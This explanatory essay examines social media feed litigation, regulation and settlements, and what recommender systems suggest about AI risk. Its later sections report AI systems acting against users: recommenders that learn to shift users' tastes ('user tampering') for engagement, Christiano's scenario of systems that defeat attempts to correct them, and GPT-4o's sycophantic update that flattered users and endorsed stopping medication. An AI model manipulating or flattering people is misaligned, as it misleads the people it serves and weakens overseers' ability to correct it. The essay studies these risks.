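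A plaintiff must prove both general causation, meaning that the product can cause this kind of injury, and specific causation, meaning that it did so in her case. The standard of proof for both is "more likely than not", so a jury may find for a plaintiff while thinking there is a 45 percent chance that she is wrong. Punitive damages require stronger, "clear and convincing" evidence. In a California civil case, only nine of the twelve jurors have to agree. These standards are looser than a scientist's, but a court can't wait for better data before deciding.

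Statistics about groups can bear on a single case, within limits. If people exposed to something are RR times as likely to fall ill as people who are not, and the whole difference is causal, then the exposure accounts for this share of the illness among the exposed:

share due to exposure = (RR − 1) / RR

The share of cases among exposed people that the exposure caused passes one half when the relative risk (RR) passes 2. The British study of 14-year-olds found a ratio of 2.65 for depression among girls who used social media heavily. If all of that difference were causal, heavy use would have caused 62 percent of the depression cases among these girls, and a court could find that it probably caused any one of them. If half the difference were causal, the share would be 31 percent. If social media only shifts everybody's symptoms by 0.05 standard deviations, the share is about 8 percent, and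 no plaintiff could win on statistics alone.

The formula leaves out people who would have become ill anyway but later or less severely, and K.G.M. claimed in part that the apps made existing troubles worse. The formula still explains why her lawyers needed evidence specific to her, such as the therapist's account. Such evidence can persuade, but the jurors could not observe how K.G.M. would have grown up without the apps.

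Her case also doesn't show how the apps affect teenagers in general. Lawyers and judges choose test cases, and not at random. The law also holds a careless defendant responsible for the full injury to an unusually fragile person, whatever the product does to the average teenager. And a jury could be wrong about K.G.M. even if the apps were making large numbers of other girls slightly more depressed. Meta's comment on the verdict, that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", is also about teenagers in general and doesn't answer a finding about one person.

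### New Mexico's two cases

A day before the verdict in Los Angeles, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had harmed children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. The state had sued under its consumer protection law, accusing Meta of misleading the public about its platforms' safety, including about the sexual exploitation of children, and of taking unfair advantage of children's inexperience. Much of the harm at issue came from adults who contacted minors, which has little to do with the order of posts in a feed.

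Under that law, the state had to prove unfair or deceptive conduct but did not have to identify any child whom the conduct had made ill. The penalty is likewise based on how many times Meta broke the law, not on an estimate of the damage to children. New Mexico allows up to $5,000 for each violation, so $375 million corresponds to 75,000 violations at the maximum rate.

The combined penalty later reached $942 million, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026), which places it early in the year. EPIC, an American privacy group, dates the judgment of nearly $1 billion to August. The two dates most likely refer to different stages of one case, since a second phase before a judge was due to follow the jury's verdict.

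News reports often mention this penalty alongside a much larger New Mexico penalty from a separate dispute. In October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about data privacy and its handling of hate speech, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*. That case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal and involved no finding about addictive design or teenagers' health. Meta has said it will appeal.

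### Test cases that ended without a verdict

No other young plaintiff's case against the companies had produced a verdict by late November 2026. A plaintiff known as R.K.C. was due to go to trial in August, but settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube and then dropped the remaining claims against Meta without a settlement. The first school district chosen for trial settled with all four companies.

The next trial in Los Angeles combined the cases of S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi. TikTok and YouTube settled first. Meta settled with S.J. shortly before the trial and with K.D.B. on 30 October, after jury selection had begun. That left Snap as the only defendant, facing its first jury. It had planned to argue that Snapchat is mainly a messaging app and differs from Instagram and Facebook, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in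 another case about social media’s harms* (2026). Snap settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements.

Reports give different ages for when the two plaintiffs started using the platforms, and these basic facts remain untested. Novak Jones (2026), in *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, writes that the plaintiffs said they had used YouTube from as early as age three and the other platforms from around nine. The Straits Times, citing court documents, reports that they were 13 and 15 when they started using the apps their lawyers called addictive. The accounts may refer to different apps, but a trial would have had to establish whether each girl became ill before or after she joined, because a girl who was already ill has a weaker claim.

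The companies had reasons to settle that don't depend on whether they caused the harm. Critics quoted in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) think the companies feared juries and the release of internal documents. The Straits Times reports that a settlement spares chief executives from testifying, and that sources close to Meta cited "business reasons" for settling. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company sees a one in three chance of a $6 million verdict and expects to spend $3 million on the trial. Going to trial would cost it $5 million on average, so settling for less would save money.

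Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Meta paid two teenagers a total of $7 million and that other settlements were $2 million to $2.5 million. Paying even $2 million to each of the roughly 7,800 plaintiffs who are not school districts would cost about $15.6 billion. The actual amount per case would probably be much lower, because the remaining cases would not attract the publicity that test cases do, and many may be weaker. But the sum helps explain why the companies care so much about the outcomes of the first few cases.

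On 20 November Bloomberg reported that YouTube had agreed in principle to pay about $3 billion to thousands of school districts and to add safeguards for teenagers, according to CNA's *YouTube nears $3 billion settlement with US school districts over addiction claims*. Most districts would have to sign the deal, and Gonzalez Rogers would have to approve it. Meta, TikTok and Snap still face a trial in February 2027 over the schools of Tucson, Arizona, and the next cases in Los Angeles are due in March.

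### Meta's settlement with the states

The largest settlement so far ended a lawsuit that a group of states filed in 2023. They accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use among children, deceiving the public about the risks, and collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. In June 2026 Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the claims before trial, finding that too many facts were in dispute. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial in Oakland on 18 August. Mosseri testified on 25 August, and the parties announced a settlement the next day, before Zuckerberg had testified.

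Reports of the settlement's value range from $17 billion to more than $18 billion, mainly because some include Texas. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists 51 attorneys general, from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta (2026) counts 52 because it includes Texas, which negotiated separately. Florida and New Mexico were the only states that did not take part. The table's first row uses the split from Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026), and the second uses Meta's figures.

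| Billions of dollars, over ten years | Guaranteed | Conditional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 states, D.C. and three territories | 12.1 | 5.0 | 17.1 |
| The same with Texas | 12.7 | 5.3 | About 18 |

The rows differ by $0.9 billion, while Texas announced more than $1 billion. Rounding in Meta's figures could explain the gap. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reconciles the totals in the same way. Meta therefore has to pay close to $12.7 billion, or about $1.3 billion a year, regardless of what its rivals do.

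Meta will pay the conditional part only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits for teenagers and each pay a matching sum. According to state officials and *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), the condition also covers Snap. Some of the rules for Meta would also become stricter if its rivals made similar commitments.

| Default for users under 18 | At first | If rivals join |
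|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook | One hour per app |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of both rules | Five years | Ten years |

Only a parent can lift these limits, and neither applies to direct messages. As Meta words it, the stricter daily limit would halve a teenager's time if they use only Instagram, but leave two hours if they split their time equally between both apps. Teenagers will also get reminders after 15 minutes of continuous use and after 60 and 90 minutes of total use in a day. Meta will mute most notifications during school hours, hide like counts by default and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.

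The terms change the ranking itself very little. Teenagers will be able to choose a feed that Meta's recommendation systems don't personalize and to switch off autoplay, but personalization and autoplay will stay on unless they or their parents act. Few Twitter users turned off its ranking when they had the choice, and there is no obvious reason why 15-year-olds would be more likely to do so. Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement doesn't change infinite scroll. Meetali Jain, a lawyer who campaigns for tech accountability, objected that it relies on parents instead of changing algorithms designed to keep children on the platforms. Gioino (2026) reports in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* that New Mexico's attorney general complained that the settlement omits protections his state had won.

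On the evidence available, time limits may be more likely to help than unpersonalized feeds. Leaving Facebook or Instagram made adults feel slightly better on average, whereas nobody has shown that an unpersonalized feed improves a teenager's mood. But people who left Instagram in the 2020 experiment spent the time on other apps. Meta makes the same point in asking its rivals to join. It has a commercial interest in doing so, since it could otherwise lose young users to them, but the argument may still be right.

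Meta admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement, which needed Gonzalez Rogers's approval. Individuals and school districts can still sue. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance and report to the states, but Bansal and Hendrix quote a former Facebook employee who worries that the full reports will stay confidential.

Researchers may learn more from the settlement than from the trial it ended. Meta has agreed to share consenting users' data with a new research foundation. Because the settlement's rules apply only in participating states, researchers could also compare changes in teenagers' sleep and symptoms in Georgia or Alabama with changes across the border in Florida. Separate state laws and teenagers who misstate their age would complicate the comparison, and it couldn't separate the effects of the night block from those of the daily limit or hidden likes. But unlike the experiments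 with adults, it would cover adolescents and whole groups of friends.

Other companies have settled with fewer states. TikTok agreed in September to pay Alabama at least $100 million and add safety features, ABC News' *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (2026) reports. Rhode Island sued TikTok on 23 November, alleging that the company designed its app to drive compulsive use by children and misled parents about the app's safety, according to The National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #518* (2026).

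### The European Commission and TikTok

European regulators can act without proof that a platform has made a particular child ill or left teenagers as a group worse off. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks that their design creates, including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. To find a breach, the European Commission has to show that the assessment or the measures were inadequate.

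In April 2024, the European Commission threatened to suspend a rewards scheme in TikTok Lite, a version of the app that TikTok had launched in France and Spain. The scheme gave users points, exchangeable for vouchers, for watching and liking videos. The Commission objected that TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction before the launch. TikTok paused the scheme within days and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the European Union. The scheme had run for only a few weeks, too briefly for anyone to measure its effect on health.

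The case against the main app has taken longer. The Commission opened proceedings in February 2024, and on 6 February 2026 it issued preliminary findings that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender system. The Commission thought TikTok had paid too little attention to signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often users opened it. It also thought the screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss and the parental controls required too much time and skill from parents.

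The Commission suggested that TikTok might have to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. These measures would change the feed's design more than Meta's American settlement does. TikTok rejected the findings as false and without merit. The findings are preliminary, and TikTok may inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

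Acting on risk makes sense when a harm is diffuse, but the signs the Commission relies on are also forms of engagement. Opening an app 20 times a day might be compulsive or might mean that a user's friends are there, and neither the regulator nor the platform can easily tell which from behaviour alone. A platform could also reduce night-time use without making anyone healthier. The Act requires a reduction in risk, so showing that users became better off would take a separate study.

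### Australia's minimum age

Australia restricted children's access to social media instead of regulating feed design. A law passed in November 2024 and in effect since 10 December 2025 requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snapchat, X, YouTube, Reddit, Kick and Twitch. Parents cannot consent to an exception. Companies face penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but the law does not penalize children or parents.

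Australia's government had to persuade Parliament that delaying access was wise, but it did not have to prove in court that the platforms had injured anyone. To enforce the law, the eSafety Commissioner has to show only that a company failed to take reasonable steps. Reddit has challenged the law in the High Court, arguing that it restricts political communication, which is more a constitutional question than a psychological one.

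In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, so many of them must have had several accounts, and some of the accounts were probably dormant. The number also doesn't show how many children stopped using social media, because they can open new accounts with a false age, borrow an older sibling's, move to an app outside the law, or watch YouTube without logging in. In its first compliance review, in March, eSafety reported that many children still had accounts and raised concerns about several of the biggest platforms.

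These early results measure enforcement. eSafety has commissioned a longer evaluation of health effects that follows young people and their parents, and Stanford University researchers are among those involved. The law also requires an independent review within two years. Because a whole school year is supposed to leave the platforms at once, Australia's experience could help show what happens when peers quit together, which studies that paid individuals to quit could not test.

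Incomplete enforcement will make any improvement in children's symptoms hard to detect. Suppose that giving up social media improves a child's symptoms by 0.1 standard deviations, and that 30 percent of the children covered give it up. The average improvement would then be 0.03 standard deviations, which only a very large survey could distinguish from zero. Even a clear improvement would result from losing accounts altogether, so it would not isolate the effect of ranking.

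## What the record of feeds supports in arguments about AI

Courts and legislators have mostly asked whether feeds injure children. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI use the same feeds to argue more broadly that software that optimizes for a measurable target can gradually change people and institutions in ways nobody chose.

### Russell's claim about predictable users

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known version of this claim in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that an algorithm that maximizes clicks will change what users like rather than look for items they already like. In a passage reproduced in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he writes, "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable."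 In his view, people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm learns to make users more extreme. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

Russell was more careful in his written testimony to the US Senate, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), where he based the claim on "theoretical analysis and simulations" and appealed to common sense for the link between extreme views and predictability. The argument is mainly about incentives, and it could be right about them even if it doesn't describe what any real feed does.

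### When it pays to change a user

Suppose a feed carries cooking videos and videos about a long political feud. A user clicks on a cooking video with probability 0.30 every time one appears. The feud is confusing at first, so the user clicks with probability 0.20 for the first five showings. After that the user knows who everyone is and clicks with probability 0.50. Over 20 showings, the expected numbers of clicks are

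cooking only: 20 × 0.30 = 6.0

feud only: 5 × 0.20 + 15 × 0.50 = 8.5

A short-sighted system, which picks whatever is most likely to get the next click, always shows cooking videos, so it never gets data on what the user does after a fifth feud video. A far-sighted system, which maximizes total clicks, shows the five feud videos despite their poor results and changes the user's preferences, without anyone having to program it to do so.

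The outcome depends on the numbers. The feud overtakes cooking only at the eighth showing, and over 20 showings it comes out ahead only if the later probability exceeds one third. Far-sighted systems usually discount later rewards. If each showing counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, the feud still wins, but cooking narrowly wins at 80 percent.

The example also reveals a problem with Russell's wording. The user who has come to like the feud clicks more often but is harder to predict. Someone who always guessed "no click" would be right 70 percent of the time about cooking but only half the time about the feud. Predictability helps a click-maximizing system only if it helps the system find items people will click on, since a person who never clicks is perfectly predictable but useless to it. Russell therefore also has to assume that people with extreme views click more, or that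 their clicks are easier to obtain.

The arithmetic also doesn't show that the change is bad. The numbers would be the same if the feud videos were chess lessons and the viewer were taking up a hobby.

### How far ahead real feeds look

Most of the ranking that companies have described covers only the near term, because it adds up the predicted reactions to one post. Some predictions cover a slightly longer period, such as Instagram's estimate of whether the first post will keep a user there for the rest of the session. Engineers can train a system to optimize for much later outcomes with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow, including delayed ones.

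Companies have used this method. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes optimizing for long-term engagement as a growing trend and cites work by YouTube and Meta that improved real-world performance. One person who answered the forum question pointed to a Facebook system that used reinforcement learning to adjust notifications. They became more concerned after reading about it, but noted that a short-sighted method might have worked as well.

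Even a system that can plan has to learn that changing people increases engagement. In the feud example, it would have to credit a click on the twelfth video to the first five, although the user might have seen thousands of other posts in between. The forum questioner doubted that current algorithms could do this, and expected any gain from changing people to be lost in the noise or smaller than the gain from showing them what they already like. This objection is strong for political convictions that take years to form, but weaker for habits that form in an evening. The questioner also pointed out that introducing someone to a new YouTube channel can change what they click on without changing what they want.

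### Selection without planning

Short-sighted systems can change people too. Suppose that a tenth of users see five feud videos because friends share them. These users then click on feud videos half the time, and once engineers have retrained the model on the new logs, it keeps showing them more of these videos. Average clicks per showing rise from 0.30 to 0.32. Training still doesn't reward the model for leading the other 90 percent through the first five videos.

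Selection among several competing models could give a learning system an incentive to change the data it will later face. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change their future data in this way. In its simplest test, a system has to predict two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But guessing more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable in the next round. A system can therefore reduce its future errors by making a worse prediction now.

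Systems trained in the ordinary way ignored this opportunity. The researchers then trained many systems side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. These systems often did make the worse prediction, although each one's training still rewarded only immediate accuracy. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made this more common.

Krueger and his co-authors also ran a simple simulation of a news feed in which seeing an article on a topic always increased a reader's interest in that topic, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. Selection among 20 recommenders made predictions more accurate, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. The researchers stress that they built these reactions into the simulation, so it shows only that selection can speed up such changes.

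A/B testing is also a form of selection, because the company keeps whichever version raises its metrics. In the feud example, cooking does better in a test that ends after seven showings per user, but the feud does better in a longer one. Platforms typically decide after one or two weeks, which limits how slow a change in taste they could accidentally select for. Longer tests help companies avoid clickbait that eventually drives users away, but they would also select for slower changes in taste. The comparison is loose, because Krueger and colleagues repeatedly copied whole models, whereas companies mostly choose among a limited number of human proposals.

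The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving each system to a different environment at every step, so that another system would benefit from whatever it had changed. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news feed. The equivalent for a platform would be to reshuffle users between versions of its recommender so often that no version kept the users it had changed.

### Experiments on simulated users

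Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use "user tampering" to mean a recommender's manipulation of people's opinions to gain later engagement. They distinguish systems that could learn to do this from systems that actually do it. A system is tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have made if recommendations had no effect on what people like. This definition is useful because it doesn't require deciding whether the software intended anything.

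In one simulation, researchers trained a recommender on five invented users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. It made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. Seeing posts from the opposing side made simulated users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. The recommender learned to identify which side a user was on. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, before switching to the left-wing posts they had become more likely to click on. It tampered in some way with every user except the centrist.

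Showing opposing posts first can increase total clicks. Suppose ten of them are enough to raise a strongly left-wing user's chance of clicking a left-wing post from 0.40, the starting value in the simulation, to the maximum of 0.75. If the recommender then shows 20 left-wing posts, it gets an average of 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.75 = 16 clicks, compared with 30 × 0.40 = 12 if it had shown only left-wing posts.

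The strategy resembles what Milli and colleagues found on Twitter, where ranked feeds contained more political tweets from readers' opponents and made readers feel worse about those opponents. But a short-sighted ranking that weights replies heavily would produce much the same feed, so the resemblance is very weak evidence that Twitter's system was tampering with anyone.

Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes could change. In the simulation, users with certain tastes chose less randomly than others, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving people towards those tastes. The researchers scored each user's choices by the user's tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

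| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted | Far-sighted | Far-sighted with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted system looks best to a company that measures only current engagement. But judged by the users' original tastes, its choices had slightly negative value. The short-sighted system also changed people's tastes, though less. The last column shows results with a penalty for pushing tastes away from the original ones or from those that would have developed with random recommendations. The penalty reduced the far-sighted system's engagement by 30 percent, a loss few companies would accept voluntarily.

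These simulations show that the incentive Russell describes can exist and that systems built with standard methods can act on it. They can't show how often this happens, because in each case the researchers chose how the simulated people would react. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their simulation so that a far-sighted system would act on the incentive, and that such a system might not do so in real settings.

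They also had to decide whether to rely on the user's judgement from before the change or after it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a mathematical framework for cases in which the same event is good by a person's earlier preferences and bad by their later ones, or the reverse. It compares eight definitions of how a system could serve such a person. Each either can permit undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be practical. Judging everything by original tastes, for example, would count a teenager's growing interest in jazz as a loss.

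### What happens to real users

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gave some real users a far-sighted ranking and others a short-sighted one, then measured whose tastes changed more. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Russell told the Senate that the companies' secrecy made large-scale experiments impossible. Meta's 2020 election experiments, published the same month as his testimony, showed that such experiments are possible when a company agrees, but they did not compare far-sighted and short-sighted rankings.

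The indirect evidence is mixed. After 2019, YouTube's recommendations were on average milder than what far-right viewers chose for themselves, the opposite of what Russell's account would predict. On X, people who tried the ranked feed started following more conservative activists, so a feed can alter the choices it later learns from. That doesn't show that the change increased engagement, let alone that the system had learned to cause it.

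Platforms could test the claim about predictability with data they probably already have. Several have kept some users on a chronological feed for months or years. If ranking makes people more predictable, a fixed model should gradually become better at predicting clicks by users with ranked feeds than clicks by users with chronological ones. The comparison has to use the same randomly chosen posts for both groups, because ranking also changes what people get to click on.

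### Feeds as a precedent for a slow loss of control

Russell's claim concerns individual users, but other writers worry about whole societies that rely on systems with measurable targets. In his 2019 essay "What failure looks like", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that machine learning will make people much better at achieving whatever they can measure, and will help less with goals they can't. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to make people say they are satisfied than to help them live well. For a while, optimizing such proxies makes life better. Later, optimizing them no longer serves the original goals, but by then people depend on the systems, which have also become good at defeating attempts to correct them. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

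*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, David Krueger and colleagues, gives a different reason to expect a slow loss of control. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over these roles, institutions can neglect people without becoming weaker, and each one that does so puts pressure on the others to do the same. People can lose control this way without any single system seizing power. In this argument, recommenders are mainly an early example from culture, where software already affects which ideas spread.

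Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, warns of a similar outcome, a civilization "progressively enfeebled" as machines take over its management. He also worries that machines may gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, but he points out that culture and propaganda have long moulded preferences to suit those in power. A feed that changes tastes would therefore continue an old practice, though it works faster and on each person separately.

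Feeds match the early part of Christiano's story quite closely. Companies optimized a proxy, users and publishers came to depend on the result, and people still disagree about whether anything went wrong. The best match is from 2020, when Zuckerberg required that a wider fix to the "meaningful social interactions" formula not noticeably lower that metric.

The record of feeds contains no case in which people lost the ability to correct a system. Facebook's executives could have changed the ranking formula whenever they wanted, and both Facebook and YouTube did correct their ranking for some sensitive subjects. The record does show that people with full control over a system may decline to correct it because correction is expensive, which is a worrying but different problem.

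Feeds also provide little evidence about the central premise of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Companies still need people to watch and, for now, to make most of the posts. Users can leave, which limits how badly companies can treat them, even if friends and habit make leaving hard. A fully automated company that sold to other automated companies would not face that limit.

### The objection that writers assumed the harm

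Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, reviewed the widely read arguments for worrying about recommenders and found them unconvincing, though he did not claim that recommenders were safe. He thought the arguments mostly showed that the systems were enormous and then assumed that they were harmful. He argued that plausible stories about billions of people are only slightly better than guesses, and that even mediocre data should override them.

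He also rejected the argument that critics must have been right because the companies changed their feeds. Companies respond to public pressure whether or not the pressure is justified. YouTube's 2019 cut in recommendations of borderline videos, for example, isn't evidence that those videos had radicalized anyone.

One of the essays Shah answered, by Vendrov and Nixon, proposed better ways for users to tell recommenders what they want and stronger incentives for companies to listen. They also hoped researchers would learn from this work how to align more general AI. Shah replied that without a specific, demonstrated harm, a change could easily make things worse. For instance, a feed trained on people's considered judgements might remove all the harmless fun. One of the pair agreed that the evidence of particular harms was weak and speculative, but still expected such changes to be worthwhile.

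The deeper disagreement was about whether recommenders resemble the systems that AI safety researchers fear. Shah said that the core of the alignment problem is software that plans in new situations, and that recommenders do not do this. The reply was that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning can carry out novel sequences of actions. Shah thought most such systems merely repeat what worked before. The distinction matters less for Christiano's argument, in which simple trial and error on a bad proxy is enough to cause trouble.

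Most of the large experiments on feeds appeared after this exchange, and they resolve part of Shah's objection. Researchers have now shown by measurement that ranking can favour hostile posts and posts that users say they don't want. But the measured effects on people's attitudes are small. There is fairly strong evidence that feeds are a case of proxies diverging from users' wishes, but it doesn't establish that they are a slow catastrophe.

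Blaming the software alone also leaves out part of the cause. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* argues that many problems attributed to either human behaviour or algorithms result from both. American politicians, for example, became less civil because uncivil posts got them more attention. This is the kind of feedback loop Christiano fears, but it requires people who want attention and audiences who give it.

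### Do visible disasters teach firms to delegate less?

A more hopeful argument is that firms learn from failures. Russell expects economic incentives to favour strict standards early on, since AI failures would be "damaging to entire industries, not just to the perpetrator and victim". On this view, a company that hands an important decision to a bad system suffers a public loss, its rivals notice, and everyone delegates more carefully. The flash crash of 2010, which happened on an identifiable date and caused a measurable loss, led regulators to introduce new trading halts.

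Social media companies moved the other way, toward recommended content. TikTok had built its main feed around recommended videos from strangers, so the software could choose from nearly everything on the platform, and users did not have to follow anyone. Instagram launched Reels in August 2020, YouTube began testing Shorts the next month, and Snapchat added Spotlight in November. In January 2023 Twitter made a ranked "For you" feed the default.

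Meta expanded recommendations in its feeds after years of accusations about radicalization and the violence in Myanmar, and after Haugen's leak. Zuckerberg told investors in July 2022 that recommendations from accounts people did not follow made up about 15 percent of the Facebook feed. In April 2024 he said AI recommendations made up about 30 percent of posts in the Facebook feed and more than half of what people saw on Instagram. Rivals could easily see how fast TikTok was growing, and they copied the kind of feed that seemed to explain that growth.

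The companies responded to some problems, but mostly by making exceptions for sensitive subjects. Instagram went further in July 2022, when users, including Kim Kardashian and Kylie Jenner, complained that it was turning into TikTok. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, withdrew a full-screen design and temporarily reduced recommendations. The company reacted within days to a change that annoyed people immediately, then resumed expanding recommendations.

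### Hidden harm or small harm

Feeds may not have been corrected more broadly because the harm was hard to see, or because there was little of it. If the harm had been large but hidden from the public, the companies' own randomized tests should have detected it. Those tests typically found effects below 0.05 standard deviations on well-being and polarization, which suggests that ranking did the average user little harm within a few months.

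A harm that built up in small steps could escape these tests, because each compares a new version with the one before it. Suppose every monthly release worsened some outcome by 0.01 SD. After five years the total would be 0.6 SD, but a test of any one release would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting its effect. Platforms have enough users for that, but they would also have to measure the outcome. National surveys limit how large such a hidden total could be. Young Americans' distress scores worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022 from all causes combined, so the releases could have worsened them by 0.6 SD only if something else had greatly improved young people's mental health.

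A harm can be both small on average and hard to see. If a tiny average shift adds cases of illness that nobody can trace to their cause, no company pays for them.

Neither explanation fits the false and toxic posts that followed Facebook's 2018 switch, since the people who could have stopped that harm could see it. But the company benefited from the engagement, while the harm fell mainly on users and on people misled by false posts. A disaster leads firms to delegate less only if they bear enough of the loss. Meta did not begin to pay large sums over the design of its feeds until 2026, and its settlement with the states left ranking nearly unchanged.

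### Why OpenAI noticed its mistake within days

OpenAI made a similar mistake with a chatbot and corrected it much faster. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which resemble likes on a post. The new version flattered users, who shared screenshots of it praising absurd business ideas and supporting someone's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and later explained that the new signal had weakened the one that had been limiting flattery.

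The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. A firm that relied only on its metrics would have kept the update, much as a platform keeps a version of its feed that raises engagement.

People noticed because the change was sudden and the fault was visible in a single answer. They remembered how ChatGPT had behaved the week before, and anyone could ask it the same question and compare the results. A biased feed is much harder to recognize because other people write the posts, and each one may look ordinary. The bias is in the selection, which differs for every user, and users don't see the posts that another ranking would have chosen.

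OpenAI could also reverse the update easily because it still had the previous version, and a chatbot that endorses dangerous decisions is an obvious embarrassment to its maker. The episode supports the view that firms correct visible failures quickly. It is much weaker evidence that they would correct a chatbot that becomes slightly more flattering with each of fifty updates, because users would get used to each version before the next.

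User approval can also make a correction harder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they missed the older model's warmth, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Some may have been right that it suited them better. Others may have come to prefer it because they had spent months talking to it, in which case the model had partly shaped their approval of it.
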